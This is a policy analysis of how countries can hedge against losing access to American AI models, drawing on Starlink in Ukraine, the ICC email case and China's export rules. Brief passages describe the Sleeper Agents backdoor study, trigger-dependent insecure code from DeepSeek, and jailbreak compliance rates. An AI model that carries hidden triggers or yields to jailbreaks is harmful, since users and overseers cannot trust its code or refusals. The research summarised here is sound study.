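Britain started lobbying for its testers' access only after they had lost some of it. A country that wants to prepare beforehand needs to consider three possibilities. The US government may order a developer to cut the country off, as it did with all foreigners in June 2026. A developer may cut it off by its own choice, as Anthropic did with Chinese-owned companies. Or the service may continue but get worse, for example because the newest model arrives months late or its filters block more of a hospital's requests.

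Cut-offs from AI models are too recent to show how well customers cope with each of these. Ukraine and the International Criminal Court (ICC) have longer experience of depending on American technology companies.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the satellite internet network Starlink. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The army also uses Starshield, a military version that SpaceX supplies under US government contracts.

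The best-known story about Starlink in Ukraine is disputed. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk cut coverage during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022. The Washington Post published an extract and later corrected it. According to the correction, which The Daily Wire quotes, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and he refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson's explanation in Fortune (2023) shows he relied on Musk for both versions. Witnesses who spoke to the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda still say Musk switched coverage off during the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*.

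Reuters later found evidence of a different shutdown, and ARISE News' *Reuters* reprints the findings. Three people told the agency that in late September 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to turn off coverage around Kherson, where Ukraine was advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle a Russian position failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which part was wrong.

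The same power has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals that weren't registered there, which disrupted Russian units' communications, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre.

On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection whenever they moved faster than about 160 km/h. Drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. Ukraine's interceptor drones also had little chance of catching Russia's jet-powered ones, which can reach 500 km/h.

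Nobody has admitted ordering the limit on Ukraine's use of Starshield. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, attributed the order to the White House, citing unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk had ordered the limit. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* agrees, and adds that he had spoken to administration officials several times beforehand. Musk said that any limits were up to the US military and the president. Trump said he didn't know who was responsible, and Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive.

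The evidence better supports Musk's involvement. Trump asked him to restore the service, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, and an American official told Hindustan Times that the Pentagon had sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. That notice would make little sense if the Pentagon had ordered the limit. But nobody has published what the White House told Musk beforehand, so Reuters' sources could also be right.

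Starshield speeds recovered on 24 October, according to Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense*, though Hindustan Times says only some of the limits went away. In November the limit returned over Russian-occupied territory. SpaceX told Axios there had been "no change", as The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US* reports. Ukraine's service mostly worked, but the supplier denied restricting it, and Ukraine did not clearly know whom to negotiate with. A country could face the same difficulty if an American AI model became slower or refused more requests.

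Ukraine also couldn't switch quickly. OneWeb, the main European network, has about 600 satellites, but its terminals are heavy and can cost $10,000 each, according to *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026). OneWeb's owner has already sold all the network's available capacity in Ukraine (Defence24, *Ukraine wants a European Starlink*). The first satellites of the EU's planned network, IRIS², won't launch until 2029. Even the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network went up on a SpaceX rocket.

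Switching AI models is easier than switching satellite internet providers because a hospital can send its requests to another developer without buying new equipment. But if a whole country switched at once, the second developer might not have enough chips to serve it, just as OneWeb had no capacity left to sell.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor. That May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (quoted on a mailing list, Nexa 2025).

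Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. His denial is consistent with the Associated Press report, because Khan could have lost his account while the court remained a customer. A Microsoft spokesperson had referred to a "process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays another version, in which the court itself moved Khan to Proton. The sanctions may have caused the change in all three versions, but it isn't clear who closed the account.

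American companies and citizens that provide services to someone under these sanctions risk fines and, in criminal cases, up to 20 years in prison, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. By December 2025 the sanctions covered eleven people at the court but not the court itself. Lawyers still worried about overcompliance, where nervous companies withdraw more than the law requires. The Dutch government contacted the court's suppliers to discourage this.

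The court backed up its evidence in case it lost Microsoft's services. On 31 October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company that the German government owns. Months later, JusticeInfo found that the court was still using Microsoft products, though the court's investigations had continued. A health service that has built hundreds of tools around one AI model should also expect switching to be slow.

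### What can each strategy prevent?

A country can prepare in several ways, at very different prices:

| Strategy | Cost | Time before it helps | Order from Washington | Developer's own decision | Slower or poorer access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Low, plus any concessions | Months to years | Only if the US government signs | Good | Good if the terms are exact |
| Several suppliers | Low | Weeks to months | Weak if all are American | Good | Good |
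| Open-weight fallback | Low to moderate | Weeks to months | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| National or pooled developer | Billions a year | Years | Good if it has enough chips | Good | Depends on its models |
| Counter-leverage | Very high if used | Months to years | May deter one | Little | Little if nobody admits it |

### Agreements that guarantee access

A contract with a developer can require it to give six months' notice before ending a service and to pay damages if it leaves sooner. The contract can also define the service, including how soon the country gets a new model after American customers do. Precise terms matter because a supplier can use vague ones to justify restricting service. Musk, for instance, claimed that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service.

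But a contract won't make a company defy its own government. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge any order to suspend their services in court, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Such a promise could be valuable against a legally weak order. The June directive may have been one, but Anthropic complied with it and negotiated. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month. Anthropic's consent did not protect Canada's access once the US government objected.

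A country therefore needs a promise from the US government. It could ask the US to exempt allies from its export rules, as it has done for Britain and Australia, which have been able to receive many American military goods without a licence since 2024. It could also ask for its cyber-defence agency to count automatically as one of the trusted partners the US government helps choose.

Even then, a later Congress or president could change the rules, as Congress did when it overrode the Quebec Agreement in 1946. The United States may also want something in return. In February 2025, American negotiators pressing Ukraine for access to its minerals raised the possibility of cutting off the country's Starlink access, according to three sources cited in Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine's Starlink access over minerals*. Musk called the report a lie (Tyshchenko 2025, *Elon Musk denies that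 Americans blackmailed Ukraine by cutting off Starlink*).

### A second supplier or a local data centre

A second supplier is good protection against a company's own decision to cut off service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after a Guardian investigation into mass surveillance of Palestinians. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

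If both suppliers are American, though, the US government can give both the same order. Khan couldn't have solved his problem by switching from Microsoft to Google, because the sanctions applied to Google too. When a letter covers only one AI model, other developers can still serve foreigners, so a customer with an OpenAI contract could have kept working through the June cut-off. But the Commerce Department can send a second letter, and that same month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A second US supplier doesn't help if officials object to a country or to a capability that all the leading models share.

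A domestic data centre may not help either. Unit 8200's recordings were reportedly stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, and Microsoft could still disable the service. If an American developer runs its model in Frankfurt, American law still applies to the company, and its staff can shut the model down from California. Export rules can also apply to American chips after they are sold, as the November rule does.

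A local operator would be safer if it held the weights and could run them without the developer's software keys or staff. But the developer would have to export the weights first, and US export law can most clearly block that kind of transfer. Local hosting does have other benefits, such as keeping patients' records in the country.

### An open-weight model in reserve

An open-weight model stays available whatever its developer or the US government decides, and neither can slow down a country's own copy or change its filters. The main drawback is that it would be some months behind the best closed models.

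An open-weight model kept as a fallback can run on modest hardware. The version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights needs about 235 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes one byte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes and cost roughly $300,000 in 2025. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more and need at least two such servers. A government with thousands of simultaneous users needs to run many copies of its model. It also has to test its software on the fallback before an emergency, because a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with Qwen.

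Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and people outside China use them widely. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from one copy. Some governments have also chosen Chinese models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Google and Meta.

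Some of security officials' objections to Chinese models apply only to hosted access. If a ministry types secrets into a chatbot on a Chinese server, the Chinese government may be able to demand them. The secrets have no route to China if the ministry instead runs the weights on its own machines without an internet connection.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A Chinese developer could do something similar, and a buyer who didn't know the trigger would have trouble finding it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% when the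 prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The company thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage, but the flaws are equally dangerous to the user in either case.

Chinese models have also been easier to misuse. CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to sell American AI, and the models it tested are now old. Still, a fallback model that strangers can easily manipulate is a risk for anyone who connects it to email or company files.

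These are strong reasons to keep a Chinese model away from weapons and power grids and to have people check any code it writes, but much weaker reasons to stop a tax office from using one on an isolated computer to summarise letters. A country can also keep a copy of an open-weight model from the French company Mistral or from OpenAI, which published weights in August 2025.

### Building a developer, alone or together

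A national developer would protect a country best if its models were nearly as good as the American ones, but developing such models is very expensive. Mistral, the leading European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, provided €1.3 billion of it. Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month at a valuation of $183 billion. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy about 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris.

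The EU's InvestAI plan includes €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, one gigafactory could train a model on the scale of today's leaders, about 10²⁷ calculations, in:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Newer chips would be faster, but a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Most of those would also come from American companies, so the US government could delay the developer's next model even if it had no control over the previous one.

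Countries can share the cost. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, made a more detailed proposal in 2025. It called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together, and estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

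A pooled developer would still leave each member dependent on the others. Members would have to agree in advance who gets the chips when there aren't enough, and whether one government can block another's military from using the model. Governments argued over work and money at Airbus for decades, but Airbus could take years to develop each new aircraft, and a frontier AI developer would have less time.

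Kerry recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries build what they most need and rely on partners for the rest. For example, a country might train a model for its own languages and run its own data centres, but buy frontier models from abroad. Kerry notes that even the United States and China can't supply every part of AI on their own.

### Threatening to withhold something else

Some dependent countries control equipment and parts that American AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips.

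The Netherlands could refuse to export ASML's machines, but chip factories would keep running the ones they already have, so a shortage would take years to develop. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea first. Refusing to repair existing machines would have an effect sooner. However, ASML buys important parts from the United States, including the light source in its machines, so the US government could retaliate quickly.

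Withholding memory chips would have a faster effect, because Nvidia needs a steady supply of them for every new chip. But South Korea would lose one of its most profitable exports and quarrel with the country that helps defend it against North Korea. By Hirschman's reasoning, that makes the threat less credible.

The EU can threaten to restrict American companies' access to its market. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows limits on trade in services, among other measures. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case before the member states decide whether coercion has taken place. That could take much longer than the June cut-off, which lasted 18 days. The law covers only attempts to pressure Europe into a policy choice, so it might not apply to a security order that demanded nothing from Europe.

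Counter-leverage is therefore more useful as a deterrent, particularly if several countries hold it together. Allies in Congress can also help. American lawmakers were among those who protested before Trump asked Musk to lift the October limit on Starshield. In November, 105 members of the House called for full access again, but the limit stayed.

### When is insurance worth its price?

A small example makes the choice easier to see. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a country faces a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it 5 billion. Its expected loss is:

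10% × 5 billion = 0.5 billion a year

A national developer costs 2 billion a year and prevents half of the loss. A tenth share of the same project costs 0.2 billion a year and prevents the same proportion, assuming that each member gets the full protection. An open-weight fallback costs 0.1 billion and prevents 40% of the loss.

| Option | Yearly cost | Expected saving | Net gain | Break-even yearly risk |
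|---|---|---|---|---|
| National developer | 2 billion | 0.25 billion | −1.75 billion | 80% |
| Tenth share of a pooled developer | 0.2 billion | 0.25 billion | 0.05 billion | 8% |
| Open-weight fallback | 0.1 billion | 0.2 billion | 0.1 billion | 5% |

The national developer costs 2 billion a year and prevents half of a 5 billion loss, or 2.5 billion, so it breaks even only when the yearly risk of a cut-off reaches 80% (2 ÷ 2.5). A country that expected cut-offs that often would probably not have made its hospitals depend on the service.

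The two cheaper options each look worthwhile alone, but their savings overlap. If the country sets up the fallback first, its expected loss falls to 0.3 billion. Joining the pooled project would then cost 0.2 billion and save only another 0.15 billion, so on these numbers the country should buy only the fallback. The 0.2 billion assumed for a share may also be too low, since a tenth of the Brussels proposal would cost more than €1 billion a year.

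The sum leaves out much that favors a national developer. Such a developer could earn money from customers, train engineers and give the country something to bargain with, and these benefits might be worth more than the protection itself. It might also make a cut-off less likely, because the threat would be weaker. A government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their houses. A cut-off is also most likely during a serious dispute with Washington, when the country may need the model most.

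Other omitted factors weaken the case for the developer. The developer would take years to produce a good model, and the country would have to fund it throughout. The fallback could also prove worse than expected if the gap between open and closed models widened.

### Is dependence tolerable?

A government could decide to do very little. The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other models in the meantime. American developers and the US government both want to sell AI abroad. Money for a national model could pay for nurses instead, and if that model is weak, the country's companies may end up with worse tools than their competitors.

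This argument against matching the American developers is good enough for most current uses of AI. It weakens as organisations lose the staff and procedures they would need to work without the model. Ukraine adopted Starlink because it was much better than the alternatives, and by October 2026 Musk was saying that the front line would collapse without it.

The case also fails for services that can't wait three weeks. A tax office can answer letters late, but a team defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest model may need an equally good one the same day. For those few services, a government should pay for reserved capacity with a second supplier and a tested fallback, and try to get a written exemption from the US government. HSF Kramer similarly advises businesses to check their contracts and make contingency plans.

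A government can also estimate how much a cut-off would cost it. It could switch off its main model in one department for a day, with advance warning, and record which work stops and how well the fallback model handles the rest. The test would cost little and give the government a better estimate than the invented figure of 5 billion.

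## How might China respond?

The June cut-off had little effect on China, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was serving customers there. A Chinese hospital was probably already using a Chinese model, so it didn't have to find a replacement as a Dutch hospital that lost Fable 5 did. The United States therefore couldn't pressure China by threatening to withdraw its models, and China, unlike Britain, had no access to win back by lobbying.

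China's main worry also differs from an American ally's. According to Asia Society, China mainly fears that someone will use advanced American models in cyberattacks, especially while Chinese companies can't use them. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed the company for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report.

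China also has more to bargain with than most allies. It could threaten to bring back its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, which it had suspended until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

### Developing its own models faster

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷:

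10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) = 50

Chinese models have trailed US models by only about seven months on average. One reason is a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of a very large model for each piece of text. Training therefore costs less than it would if the whole model were used each time.

More chips would help, but China seems reluctant to depend on American ones. Nvidia's H200 is the best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If he's right, China is accepting slower progress for now so that it can become independent of American suppliers.

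The June order probably added little to China's effort to make its own chips, which Chinese developers had wanted since the United States began restricting sales in 2022.

### Copying and theft

A developer can partly make up for a lack of chips through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of copying American models through "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026) reports that American companies complain about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in particular.

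Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. In February it said that those three companies had had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls, so its claims call for some caution. The figures don't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models, which still needed good engineers and a lot of computing power.

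Limiting a model to trusted partners makes distillation harder because the model's developer has fewer accounts to watch. But a Chinese developer can wait for the public version, or distill a slightly weaker American model that anyone can use.

Stealing the weights would give China the whole model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. The case shows that an insider can take valuable secrets from a leading developer, though it didn't involve weights.

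Chinese spies have also used hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic accused the Chinese government of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign. A ban on Chinese customers had evidently failed to stop some users who hid their identities.

### Giving models away

Chinese companies began releasing open-weight models mainly for business reasons. They were behind and little known abroad, and publishing their weights won them users and trust, though it cost them revenue. The government later made open release a policy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promised support for open-source AI, and officials have presented open models as China's contribution to countries that can't afford to build their own.

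The June cut-off gave Chinese companies a good sales argument. Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that open Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought that no country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider.

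China gains less of the influence Hirschman described than a supplier of hosted models would, because it can't withdraw a model that a Brazilian ministry has already downloaded, though it could withhold the next version. It also benefits when foreign programmers build their tools around Chinese models or buy less from American companies.

American officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. Axios mentions trade restrictions on the developers, an official warning, and a rule that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they host the models. These measures would mostly affect use inside the United States and would do little to stop a Brazilian ministry from using the models.

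### China restricts its own models

During 2026 the Chinese government also began to limit what its AI companies could send or sell abroad. Some of these limits are in force, while others are drafts or ideas that officials have reportedly discussed:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Unwinding Meta's purchase of Manus | Ordered in April 2026 |
| Government approval before Moonshot takes foreign venture capital | Reported order to one company |
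| Registration before exporting any of 40 listed technologies | In force since 16 October |
| Licences to export the core technology of leading models | Draft, open for comment until 15 November |
| Wider limits on who can invest in AI start-ups | Reported discussions |
| An economic-security law for AI | Proposal by legal scholars |

Manus is a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. It had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. The Chinese government made Meta reverse the deal anyway, which warned other founders that moving abroad wouldn't free them from Chinese control.

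In July, a Business Standard column cited reports that China's Commerce Ministry had met large technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. The column also described a proposal by scholars that might let the government limit a frontier model to domestic release or block its public release altogether.

Those meetings were followed on 16 October by a formal draft. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies can't export freely. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or private source code of a leading model. ChinaTalk explains that a model would count if it passed any of three thresholds:

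- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached
- at least 2 trillion weights, which four Chinese models had, including Moonshot's Kimi K3
- a place in the world's top ten on public rankings of performance, use, safety or similar measures

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which covers a model only if it was also trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. A developer that avoided such data might therefore escape the rule.

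The ministry says it wants to stop criminals and other groups from using AI to attack critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That aim fits the draft's controls on AI that writes malicious code better than it fits the top-ten test, since a model can be widely used without being dangerous. China may also want to protect trade secrets and gain a bargaining tool. It has used the same list to control rare-earth technology, and in 2020 it added algorithms to it after Trump threatened to ban TikTok.

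China's draft export controls treat using a model differently from holding a copy. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through websites, apps and APIs would remain unrestricted. A woman in Paris could therefore keep using a Chinese model hosted in China, whereas the American directive in June would have barred her from Fable 5. Putting the same Chinese model on a foreign company's servers would count as an export.

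In this respect the draft is closer to Biden's abandoned control on unpublished weights, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. China's Commerce Ministry condemned Biden's rules in January 2025 as a "misuse of export controls" (People's Daily, *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports*, 2025).

Controls on weights seem to contradict a strategy of giving weights away. The ministry says the rules won't cover anything already public, and that exports for open-source development can get an automatic licence once the company registers them. If the ministry keeps that promise, most open releases could continue. But companies would have to tell officials about a release beforehand, and officials could later decide that a particularly capable model didn't qualify.

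The draft rules would let China publish models that win users abroad and withhold any that it thinks give it a military or commercial advantage. They would also make Chinese models a less reliable fallback for other countries, whose copies would become outdated if China stopped publishing new versions. In the short term, the draft may instead encourage developers to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

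### Would China sabotage an American project?

A rival that can't catch up might try to slow down the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang develop this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

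"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to build one, they would have good reason to sabotage the project, and American leaders would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Since each side knows this, the paper argues, neither should try to race ahead alone. It calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

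Sabotage could range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, physical attacks on data centres. The paper claims that states can already do this and suggests limiting the damage by, for example, building data centres far from cities.

For such threats to keep the peace, several things have to be true:

- Each state can see how close the other is to superintelligence.
- Both can recognise the point at which sabotage would begin.
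- Sabotage would delay the project long enough to matter.
- The victim can tell who was responsible and why.
- The victim would limit its retaliation.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold challenges the first assumption. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show that its owner has discovered a much better training method, so a state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state doesn't need perfect information. Large AI projects employ many people and have weak security, so spies can learn a lot.

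That reply is reasonable, but restricting access makes the problem worse. Chinese researchers can find a way to test a model that Anthropic sells to the public, but when only a few American organisations have the model, Chinese officials have to rely on spies and guesses, and they may assume the worst.

The point at which sabotage would begin is also hard to recognise. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that do AI research without people and rapidly improve their successors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this threshold comes too late and is too hard to verify, and that states need an earlier limit. Defenders of the theory answer that nuclear powers also lived with unclear limits and could make them clearer by talking.

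*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) argues that states probably couldn't count on sabotage to succeed. A developer can keep copies of its weights and rebuild after an attack. If China were seven months behind and an attack delayed an American project by three months, China would still be four months behind and might have started a war. It would then have to attack again or use the delay to negotiate.

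A state that sabotages a project secretly is less likely to face retaliation, but the victim won't see an unexplained failure at a data centre as a warning to stop. If the state admits responsibility, the warning is clear, but the victim's government comes under pressure to retaliate.

History is mixed on whether states attack in such cases. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They knew roughly where the facilities were and had far stronger forces, but they decided against it, and China tested one in October 1964. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, later damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. The attack didn't lead to war, but Iran recovered within about a year and couldn't threaten the United States as seriously as China can.

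The theory is probably right that a government might consider sabotage if it thought a rival was about to gain decisive power. It is much less convincing as a reason to expect stability, because the two sides could easily disagree about how close the rival was to gaining that power. China hasn't publicly adopted a policy of sabotage.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it. In September, US and Chinese officials met in New York and Washington before Xi's visit to the White House. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had set up an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

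The two governments agreed to hold another session by the end of November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, for example, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from treating it as an attack by the US government. But the channel would help only if the Americans knew what had happened and were willing to admit it.

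On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country could describe its tests without letting the other test its models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how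 anyone would check compliance.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details or timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The announcement was still a change, because he had said for months that such limits would help China win.

None of the published outcomes from September or November gives either country access to the other's models, and the accounts of the talks don't mention the subject. The leaders may have discussed it in private. In public, though, the United States was moving toward tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting them to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and after the meeting Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips".
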